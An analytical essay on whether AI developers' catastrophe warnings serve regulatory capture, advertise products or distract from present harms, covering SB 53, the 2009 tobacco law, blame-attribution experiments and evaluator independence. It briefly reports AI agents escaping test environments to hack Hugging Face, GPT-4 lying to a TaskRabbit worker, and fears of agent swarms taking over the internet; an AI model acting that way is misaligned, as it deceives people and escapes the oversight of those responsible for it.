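Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this argument in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He described AI as mathematics and code that people write, own and control. He argued that living things want to survive because they evolved to, and that AI, which did not evolve, is no more likely than a toaster to come alive and kill people. He also complained that people who predicted catastrophe offered no testable hypothesis.

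Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that the most intelligent people are seldom the ones who most want to rule over others. In his view, humans want to dominate because they evolved as a social species, and engineers can simply build AI with other goals. In October 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that debating existential risk was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He compared AI to jet engines, which engineers made extremely reliable by improving real engines over decades.

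These arguments are weaker now than they were in 2023. The OpenAI agents whose attack alarmed Amodei broke out of their test environments in July 2026 and together hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. They did serious damage even though nothing suggests that they wanted to dominate anyone, so the absence of an evolved will to power is less reassuring than LeCun and Andreessen made it sound. Still, the attack was far less serious than human extinction, and many informed people think the alarm is excessive, including Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, though a slowdown would also hurt his company's chip sales.

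Andreessen's demand for testable predictions is fair, and a few of the warnings now come closer to meeting it. In September Amodei wrote that he worried a swarm like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. By September 2027 it should be fairly clear whether AI agents are anywhere near that level. If they are not, Sacks will have a good example of an inflated warning. Nobody can test a prediction of extinction this way, which is a reason to judge the warnings by the intermediate steps they predict.

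Excessive fear would also do harm. The investor Gavin Baker argued in August that Amodei's warnings had helped turn Americans against AI and the data centres it needs. Amodei replied that the main cause was a "crisis of trust", and that the industry had not yet delivered on its big promises. According to *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks told CBS News in September that "this is becoming a panic", a claim that opinion polls can test.

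### How alarm could protect incumbents

The claim that the calls protect large companies draws on older work in economics. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can keep competitors out of a market, which companies cannot easily do themselves. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new airline onto the main routes since the board's creation in 1938.

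Stigler's explanation was that a few companies gain a lot from such rules while everyone else loses a little. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $5 a year and the money goes to five companies. Each company gains $100 million a year and will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but a customer has little reason to spend a day at a hearing to save $5. The theory doesn't fit every case. In 1978 Congress deregulated the airlines even though most of the large carriers objected.

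The economist Bruce Yandle added a second group of supporters in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983). Many places in the American South banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because it closed their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also enriched the bootleggers. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen cast sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists and chief executives who wanted protection from startups and open source as the bootleggers.

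Yandle's account holds whether or not the Baptists are right about alcohol, so it supports only the claim that the calls protect large companies. It also fits AI somewhat awkwardly, because the same person can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Amodei may sincerely fear AI, and his company may also profit from the rules he proposes.

Applied to AI, the argument is that a legislator who thinks a catastrophe may be two years away has little time for long hearings or small experiments, and may accept a broad law quickly. The law requires tests, audits and written safety plans, and developers have to hire specialists and lawyers to produce them. Much of this work costs about the same for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. Companies that cannot afford this work shut down, sell to a larger rival or never start, and the remaining companies can charge more.

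Suppose that complying costs $20 million a year, an invented figure. The burden on a company is that cost divided by its revenue.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $20 million | 50% |
| $500 million | $20 million | 4% |
| $20 billion | $20 million | 0.1% |
| $65 billion | $20 million | 0.03% |

The last row is roughly Anthropic's size. According to Kahn, its annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026. A rule that costs a small rival half its revenue would cost Anthropic about 0.03% of its own. Incumbents may pay less than the table shows, because they already do some of the work. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they noted that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks.

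Sacks made this argument against Amodei's second essay on 30 November 2026. He wrote that the proposed rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs with a single family of models. He thought the rules would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" inside businesses, as VandeHei and Allen reported. Having a single family of models is an advantage if the cost applies to each model. If testing a model cost $500,000, a large developer that released four models a year would pay $2 million. A small company that adapted 200 models for clients, and charged $300,000 for each, would owe $100 million on revenue of $60 million.

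Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, have a harder problem. Once they publish the weights, they cannot withdraw the model, see what its users do with it or stop someone from removing its safeguards. They could not comply with a law that made them responsible for all of that. This was LeCun's main worry. He wrote in October 2023 that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were attempting regulatory capture, and that if their campaigns succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. But a developer's inability to recall a dangerous model is also one of the best reasons to test it before release, so a rule that burdens open-weight developers is not necessarily meant to drive them out.

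The weakest part of this case is the claim that alarm leads to laws. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. The large companies also disagree with one another. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). His opposition is hard to explain if the rules would help every large company, but easier to explain if they would mainly help the leaders in frontier AI. The companies' private lobbying requests are better evidence of regulatory capture than their executives' essays.

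### Exemptions for small companies

Amodei's main reply is that rules can spare small companies. In August 2026 he wrote that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. His example was stricter testing for frontier models than for those behind them. He also said that pacing, as Anthropic would like it done, would restrain the very best models without restraining companies that were catching up. A rule like that would hurt Anthropic's business, at least while Anthropic is ahead.

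The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but it exempts them from most of its duties unless they and their affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from their internal use of the models.

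Amodei slightly overstated the exemption when he wrote that the law "completely" exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish some basic information, such as the model's intended uses, when it releases the model. It must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These duties are light, and a company with revenue of $40 million is very unlikely to have trained such a model.

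With the $500 million threshold, the invented cost of $20 million can never exceed 4% of a large developer's revenue. The small company in the table no longer pays half its revenue, so the simplest version of the fixed-cost argument is much weaker. Some unfairness remains, because a company just above the threshold still spends about 130 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic does. If that company's profit margin is 10%, the rules would cost it 40% of its profit. A company with revenue approaching $500 million might also delay growing past the threshold.

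Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. An AI laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but had nothing on sale yet would be exempt from most of the law, however capable its models were. California's legislators anticipated part of this problem, writing in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

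Critics would quote the same sentence as proof that exemptions do not last. The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The legislature could raise the thresholds as well as lower them, but a small company planning several years ahead cannot count on their being raised.

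By October 2026 the critics had a better example in a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating. It would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, a threshold one-tenth of California's. Sacks granted that parts of the draft might make sense for companies genuinely at the frontier, but he warned that its wording would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November he added that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

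A rough calculation suggests he has a point. An Nvidia H100, a common chip for training AI, can do perhaps 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, and cost about $2 an hour to rent in 2025. At that price, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million and 10^25 cost about $14 million, which many startups could raise. A fixed threshold also reaches smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, the cost of reaching the threshold falls by nine tenths in less than seven years. Legislators could fix much of this by keeping a revenue test alongside the computing one or by raising the computing threshold regularly.

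SB 53's count of computing operations includes both the original training run and any later modification, so on one reading, a startup that slightly adapts somebody else's very large open-weight model has itself trained a frontier model. The startup would have only the light duties while its revenue stayed below $500 million, but a stricter law that copied this definition without the revenue test would cover many of the custom models that Sacks has in mind.

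Exempt companies can also suffer as customers, since many startups build their products on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Higher prices would hardly matter. If a developer with revenue of $20 billion passed on the whole $20 million, a startup that spends $10 million a year on its models would pay an extra $10,000. Delays and blocked releases could do much more harm. After the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, the British government began to assess what losing such models would cost its consumers and businesses, according to Kahn. Exempting small developers does not prevent these losses, which result from restricting frontier models at all and would have to be weighed against the harm that the restriction prevents.

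Sacks prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI they were free to slow down, but should stop asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace liability. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that from 9 December the European Union would treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims would not have to prove negligence.

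Liability favors small companies because it imposes few fixed costs in advance, and a developer whose models harm nobody pays little. But it works badly for the disasters that Amodei describes. A company worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for at most 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. Nobody could sue after human extinction. Liability and testing are also compatible, and in November Amodei asked for both.

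Kahn answered the "DMV" comparison by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though all of them must follow food-safety rules that chains can meet more easily. His example shows that fixed costs need not destroy competition, but it is weak evidence about frontier AI, where training a single model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and few companies could compete even without rules. Amodei makes the same point in his own defence, arguing that AI concentrates power mainly because it needs so much computing. If he is right, regulation would add little to the protection incumbents already have, and repealing it would bring in few new competitors.

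### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

Critics of the AI developers have a good precedent in tobacco. In June 2009 President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over cigarettes. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, sold about half the cigarettes in the country and had supported FDA regulation for most of the decade. It negotiated over the bill with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, one of its fiercest critics. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the law, and opponents nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

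The nickname had some basis. The law restricted advertising, which smaller brands need more than a famous one does. Cigarettes on the market by February 2007 could stay there, while newer ones needed FDA review. The agency didn't announce its first decisions on new products until 2013, the kind of wait Sacks predicts for AI. The law also barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or cutting their nicotine to zero, so Philip Morris could be confident that its main business would remain legal. When several rivals sued over the advertising limits, Philip Morris did not join them.

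Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, who study the tobacco industry, examined the company's internal documents in 2005 and found that it had sought regulation partly to look responsible and to improve its position in lawsuits. Public-health groups supported the bill for better reasons, so both of Yandle's groups backed it.

The law also did some good. It banned cigarettes with sweet and fruit flavours, though not menthol, which had a far larger market. It stopped companies from calling cigarettes "light" or "mild", and it made them pay for the FDA's tobacco work in proportion to their market share, which avoids the fixed-cost problem. The economist Charles Courtemanche and two colleagues estimated in 2017 that the flavour ban had made teenagers 17% less likely to smoke cigarettes, though some switched to menthol or cigars. Smoking among American adults fell from about 21% in 2009 to about 11%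 in 2023, but much of that fall had other causes, including higher taxes and the spread of vaping. Lawsuits by tobacco companies kept the law's graphic warnings off packets for well over a decade.

So a law that a company wants for selfish reasons can still help the public, though perhaps less than one written without the company. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because by 2009 independent scientists had been showing for half a century that smoking kills, and Philip Morris had denied it for much of that time. Philip Morris also did not gain the monopoly that was predicted. In 2023 it sold a little under half of American cigarettes, slightly less than in 2009, in a market that had shrunk by roughly 40%.

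## The case that the warnings advertise the product and hide present harms

Sacks and Andreessen want lighter rules for AI, but another group of critics wants stricter ones and thinks that talk of catastrophe makes them harder to achieve. These critics claim that warnings of vast power are good advertising, that talk of existential risk takes attention from immediate harms, and that frightening descriptions of AI let companies blame the machine for their own decisions. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a warning could, for example, impress investors without distracting legislators.

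### Critics who want stricter rules

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Bengio and Musk. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, replied with three of her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the people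 AI already affects, such as migrants facing automated border controls and artists whose work companies had used without paying.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, developed the argument that August with Alex Hanna, Gebru's director of research. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, they wrote that the real threat of AI was wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They thought companies used "pseudoscientific research reports" to draw regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

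The journal *Nature* made this case in a June 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors wrote that the spectre of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, made a similar complaint about the industry's critics. He coined "criti-hype" for criticism that both relies on a technology's hype and feeds it. An academic who warns that an app will control everyone's mind has accepted the seller's claim that the app works. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its sellers promise, applies the idea to software that supposedly reads people's emotions. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners persuaded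 legislators to concentrate on the harm such software does in practice.

### Whether danger sells

Warnings work as advertising only if they persuade customers or investors that a product is more capable, and if the company gains more from this than it loses by frightening people. Accusing a company of doing this deliberately also requires evidence of its intentions.

The best evidence for this case comes from how companies report their tests. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examined a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told, in which GPT-4 hired a human on TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked if it was a robot. Transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, show that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given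 it a TaskRabbit account and a false name, and nudged it when it lost track of the task. OpenAI left these details out of GPT-4's system card, the document describing the model's tests and failures. The article suggested that companies publish such accounts because they are "the best advertising money can't buy".

The omission made GPT-4 look more independent than it was, though the model did come up with the lie itself. But the writer offers the advertising motive as a guess, and cites no evidence that the story brought OpenAI any customers. Researchers could test fairly easily whether such stories help sell the product, by showing some corporate buyers a system card with the alarming passages and others the same card without them, and comparing what the two groups would pay.

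Investment figures don't settle whether the warnings work as advertising either. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, just as the warnings became prominent. They think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. That seems right, since investors in 2023 could try the product themselves.

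Danger and usefulness are also harder to separate in AI than in most industries. A power company gains nothing by telling customers that its reactor might explode, because that danger doesn't make its electricity more useful. But a model that can break into a hospital's computers can also help the hospital find the weaknesses first. Even an honest warning about such a model will therefore impress some buyers, so its appeal to them is no reason to think it false.

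The same warning can also put off the public, which an advertiser would not want. Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for turning Americans against data centres. The warnings could still attract investment, since the few hundred people who decide on large investments in AI are a different audience from the residents who object to a data centre. The advertising claim is therefore plausible for investors and business customers, but the critics have not measured the effect on either group.

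### Whether existential risk crowds out immediate harms

The distraction hypothesis is that talk of existential risk reduces attention to immediate harms. Kayser-Bril (2026) argued for it in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written in April for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decisions. He began with the heads of several American cigarette companies, who met in December 1953 and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries later copied them. He argued that AI companies do something new by drawing attention to enormous future dangers, which makes the present ones look small.

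Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the order of events. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 listed AI risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement in a speech. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had helped design. Kayser-Bril writes that within months she was pushing to weaken the Act. He also points out that Musk signed the pause letter but did not pause. Musk incorporated a new AI company, xAI, that same month.

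This sequence could reflect a deliberate strategy, or a politician who found the scientists' warning convincing and separately wanted to help European business. Kayser-Bril infers the motive from who benefited and has no internal documents like those from the tobacco companies. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 with rules on hiring, credit and policing, so any plan to stop legislation on immediate harms failed at the time.

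Swoboda and colleagues tried to set out the argument precisely enough to test. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies frame discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The argument then holds that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract people from those harms. They judged the claims "largely unsupported". Executives, for example, have dominated policy debates in many industries, usually while playing risks down, so their prominence in AI probably comes from their money and power.

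Their evidence on politicians includes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The example is out of date, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which is mostly about catastrophic risk. Signing it doesn't show that he neglected deepfakes. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is not a neutral review, but readers can check each step of its argument.

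The evidence against distraction relies partly on signs that interest in immediate harms grew or held steady after 2022, but interest could have grown even if the warnings drew attention away from those harms. Suppose newspapers published 100 articles a month on biased algorithms before the warnings about extinction and 150 afterwards, but would have published 200 without them. The warnings would have reduced coverage by 50 articles a month, even though it rose by half. Only a comparison with people who did not hear the warnings can rule this out, which is why Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran an experiment.

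Existential risk did not dominate the discussion, at least in news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An AI model sorted the harms into categories, with some errors, and an article could belong to more than one category.

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
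|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

These articles covered job losses and political deception about seven times as often as extinction or loss of control. The critics could reply that environmental damage, which is already happening, got about a quarter as much coverage as existential risk. The figures also end before the warnings of 2026, and newspaper coverage is a poor guide to how legislators and regulators spend their time.

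The distraction hypothesis is more convincing as a criticism of what the companies propose, and that criticism would hold even if the public's attention had not shifted at all. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists ways that talk of existential risk is said to help companies, including by letting them appear to ask for regulation while avoiding rules on less dramatic products. A model that rejects job applicants because of their race could pass all four tests in Amodei's June proposal. Anthropic did publish a framework on job losses at the same time, but a legislator who adopted only the testing proposal would do nothing about discrimination, surveillance or the use of artists' work.

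### Price's reply to *Nature*

Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, thought *Nature*'s editors had overlooked a basic rule of safety. Price (2024) wrote in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

A precaution that costs C and would certainly prevent a disaster is worth taking if pL is greater than C, where p is the probability of the disaster and L is the loss it would cause. The larger the loss, the lower the probability needed to justify the same precaution. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers who had warned about cold weather. If only lives count, a disaster that killed all eight billion people would be more than a billion times worse,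 so the probability needed to justify the same precaution would be more than a billion times lower.

NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers put the real figure nearer one in 100. For AI, Price suggested that the risk of human extinction should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, roughly one in ten million. Anyone dismissing the danger therefore has to be extremely confident, and he did not think *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to justify that confidence. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution that referred to the worried side as "AGI Doomster Twitter", also complained that the editorial dismissed the danger without engaging with it.

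Price answered two objections. The first is that nobody has reliable probabilities for AI. He replied that risk managers often have to use rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The second is that the rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. He agreed that this is a problem for tiny probabilities, but AI researchers give much larger figures. Hubinger's, for instance, is more than a million times Price's limit.

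The argument succeeds against the editorial's headline, since it gives a good reason not to stop talking about extinction, but it does less to settle how much time the subject deserves. For the critics, C includes whatever society gives up by attending to existential risk. That loss is trivial if it is a few newspaper columns, but it may be a law against biased policing if a legislature has time to pass only one AI law in a session. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which Seth Lazar wrote with Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that a pandemic and a war involving a nuclear power seemed more urgent than AI in 2023. Price's rule doesn't address urgency. Lazar has since changed his mind about the warnings.

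Price wanted people to work on both kinds of danger because the same institutions will have to deal with both. Brauner and Chan argued similarly in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Their argument is most convincing for measures such as disclosure and outside audits, and less so for measures such as removing offensive text from training data, which Swoboda and colleagues concede might reduce bias but do nothing about existential risk.

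### Whether companies can blame the machine

Gebru and colleagues objected to phrases like "powerful digital minds" because such language leads people to treat software as an agent. They wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". Clark's "creature" is a later example of such language. Their worry is justified only if this language makes people see a mind in AI, those people blame the AI, and the company gets less of the blame as a result.

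*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested the last two steps. In one experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some also read that the AI was called Tony and liked to play the guitar. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI and the people involved. They gave Tony 10% and the nameless AI 6%, while the company's share was 23% with Tony and 29% with the nameless AI. In an earlier experiment, where participants rated each party separately, giving the AI a name and hobbies increased blame on the AI but did not reduce blame on the company. The company's smaller share in the first case may therefore partly reflect the requirement that the shares add up to 100%, and it was still larger than Tony's. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) similarly found that people kept holding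 developers responsible even when they thought the AI had played the leading part.

A newer experiment is more worrying because courts do have to divide fault into shares. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had caused harm. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again. One juror had originally given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Scaling up the other three shares in proportion would have given the company 47%. Instead, the juror lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the user's to 45% and the victim's to 25%. In most American states, the increase in the victim's share would reduce the victim's compensation.

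That juror was not typical, as jurors moved extra blame to the victim or the user in 26 of the 95 judgements that the researchers could compare in this way. But if we assume that the company should answer for everything its AI does, the count rises to 71 of 97 cases in which jurors shifted some of the AI's blame elsewhere.

Neither experiment tested warnings from developers. Joo's participants read about an AI that plays guitar, not one that might escape human control. Nguyen and colleagues also found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and believing that everyday AI systems have minds. It is therefore still a guess that frightening language leads people to blame the machine, but the risk that victims and users will bear the machine's share of the blame looks real. Legislators could address that risk by making companies liable for what their AI does. Amodei's November proposal would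 keep companies liable for their own negligence, which is a narrower duty.

### How speculative the dangers are after 2026

El Louadi (2025) published a table of AI risks in *Humanity in the Age of AI* on 30 November 2025, exactly a year before the latest calls. The table listed documented effects for lost jobs, bias and concentrated power, but "None observed" for superintelligence with the wrong goals and AI that repeatedly improves itself. El Louadi concluded that existential risk was a speculative hypothesis that mainly distracted people from the power of a few companies.

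Much of that table is still accurate. Nobody has observed a superintelligence with any goals, and people still take part in developing new models. But Amodei reported in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, so there is now some evidence of self-improvement. Loss of control has also had real victims since the attack on Hugging Face in July, so in a limited form it is an immediate harm.

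Some of the critics' technical claims have fared badly. In August 2023, Bender and Hanna compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", the fortune-telling toys, and denied that the models could reason. This was around the time of Pachocki's late night over RLSlow, whose methods led to models that work through hard problems step by step. Bender and Hanna could not have known about RLSlow, and OpenAI's secrecy was one of their complaints. Yet in January 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Bender was still arguing that when companies say "AI" they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

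Vinsel's idea of criti-hype must also be applied more carefully now. It is a fair charge against someone who worries about a power that a product lacks. Once agents have broken into a real company, a critic who discusses the break-in is not repeating a sales pitch, though one who predicts extinction from it may be going well beyond the evidence.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, took a position that has held up better. She told Quanta Magazine in April that it is a mistake to think AI has an instinct for survival, and that people trust these systems to do too much. But she added that if they had access to someone's bank account, then "even if they're just role-playing, it could still have catastrophic effects". The attack on Hugging Face three months later bore her out. How alarming the attack should be depends on what OpenAI told its agents to do and what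 access it gave them. OpenAI left the same kinds of detail out of GPT-4's system card.

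## The case that the warnings are sound but developers should not write the rules

Evan Greer directs Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI surveillance. In the group's *Statement* (2026), issued two days after Amodei's September essay, she said of AI executives, "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say," but she urged people to take seriously the warning that the technology is dangerous. She wanted legislators to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, and to write strict rules that would not undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies. Noah (2026) argued similarly in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in The New Republic. He thought Trump was a fool to say that AI needed no regulation, but he did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

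Someone can accept developers' warnings and still think developers should not write the rules. If a chemical company warns that its plant might explode, the town has good reason to inspect the plant but no reason to let the company choose the inspector. The worse the possible explosion, the more it matters that the inspector has nothing to gain from a favourable report.

People who hold this view disagree about what is wrong with the developers' proposals. Greer, Noah, Karpf and Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), mainly object to companies shaping the rules, and want the government to enforce the law against them. Safety advocates such as Mowshowitz, Bengio and the forecaster Eli Lifland mainly object that the proposals are too weak for the danger the companies themselves describe.

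### Using the laws that already exist

The FTC protects American consumers and enforces competition law. According to Karpf, Khan argued in September 2026 that the commission could be much more aggressive in enforcing the rules and holding AI companies liable for harm their products cause. The commission's main power is enforcing a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which Congress worded broadly enough to cover new technologies. In December 2023, while Khan was chair, the commission needed no new AI law to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years because its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

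The FTC could start immediately, under a law no AI developer helped write. It might also be able to enforce some of the developers' voluntary promises. If a company told customers that outsiders check its models and then denied them access, the commission could call the promise deceptive, as it has with broken privacy promises.

But the FTC usually acts after a product has hurt people, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. The ban on unfair practices covers those likely to cause substantial injury, but a court would want good evidence of that, which is hard to get for a model that nobody outside the company has used. The president also appoints the commissioners, and this president has called the danger a hoax. Existing law therefore addresses immediate harms much better than existential risk. Mowshowitz, like Amodei, wants liability as well as regulation.

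### Karpf's argument against embedded evaluators

Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But he objects that Amodei wants the public to trust the AI industry to regulate itself. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise any that got in its way, with embedded evaluators as his main example.

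Evaluators need much the same skills as the staff whose work they check, and those skills are expensive. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, while rivals were offering top engineers tens or hundreds of millions. If evaluators earned similar salaries, he expected the money to come from people already heavily invested in Anthropic. If they earned a fifth as much, about $80,000, he expected them to eventually apply to join the better-paid staff they worked beside. He concluded that evaluators would either treat the job as a route into the company or be "utterly outmatched".

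Karpf also rejected Amodei's comparison with banking. Supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it, and banks cooperate because the government can impose huge fines. Without those powers, he wrote, the arrangement looks more like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

Enron, an energy-trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Andersen, had staff working permanently in Enron's building. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing, and Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from the account. Andersen faced both of the pressures Karpf describes, money and jobs.

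The example also shows a gap in Karpf's argument. A reliable check needs legal force, but legal force does not make the checkers independent. American law already required public companies to have an outside audit, so Enron could not have refused one. Enron could still choose and pay its auditor, and that was enough to compromise the audit.

Amodei had already asked governments in September to make Anthropic's rivals accept evaluators, though Karpf gave him little credit for it. In November he wrote that all frontier companies "should be required to grant roughly employee-like access". A law like that would answer Karpf's point about bank supervisors, but it would answer his points about salaries and careers only if it also settled who chooses and pays the evaluators.

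Congress dealt with similar problems after Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 stopped auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, and put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor. Members of an audit team must wait a year before taking a top financial job at the client. Companies still pay their auditors, and banks pay for much of their supervision, but the bank regulator sets the fees and hires the examiners, and a senior examiner must wait a year before joining a bank they oversaw. So the industry's money need not ruin an evaluation if the company cannot withdraw it from an evaluator it dislikes.

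Even bank supervision fails sometimes. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on complex trades in London, although one federal regulator alone had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had withheld information and that the examiners had not followed up when traders breached their risk limits. Legal power had not helped the examiners notice the problem in time, but it let regulators fine the bank about $920 million afterward, which gave the bank a financial reason not to repeat it.

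### The dispute over METR

Amodei suggested METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, as the evaluator. It grew out of the team at the Alignment Research Center that ran the TaskRabbit test on GPT-4. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, for reasons that Karpf partly relied on.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

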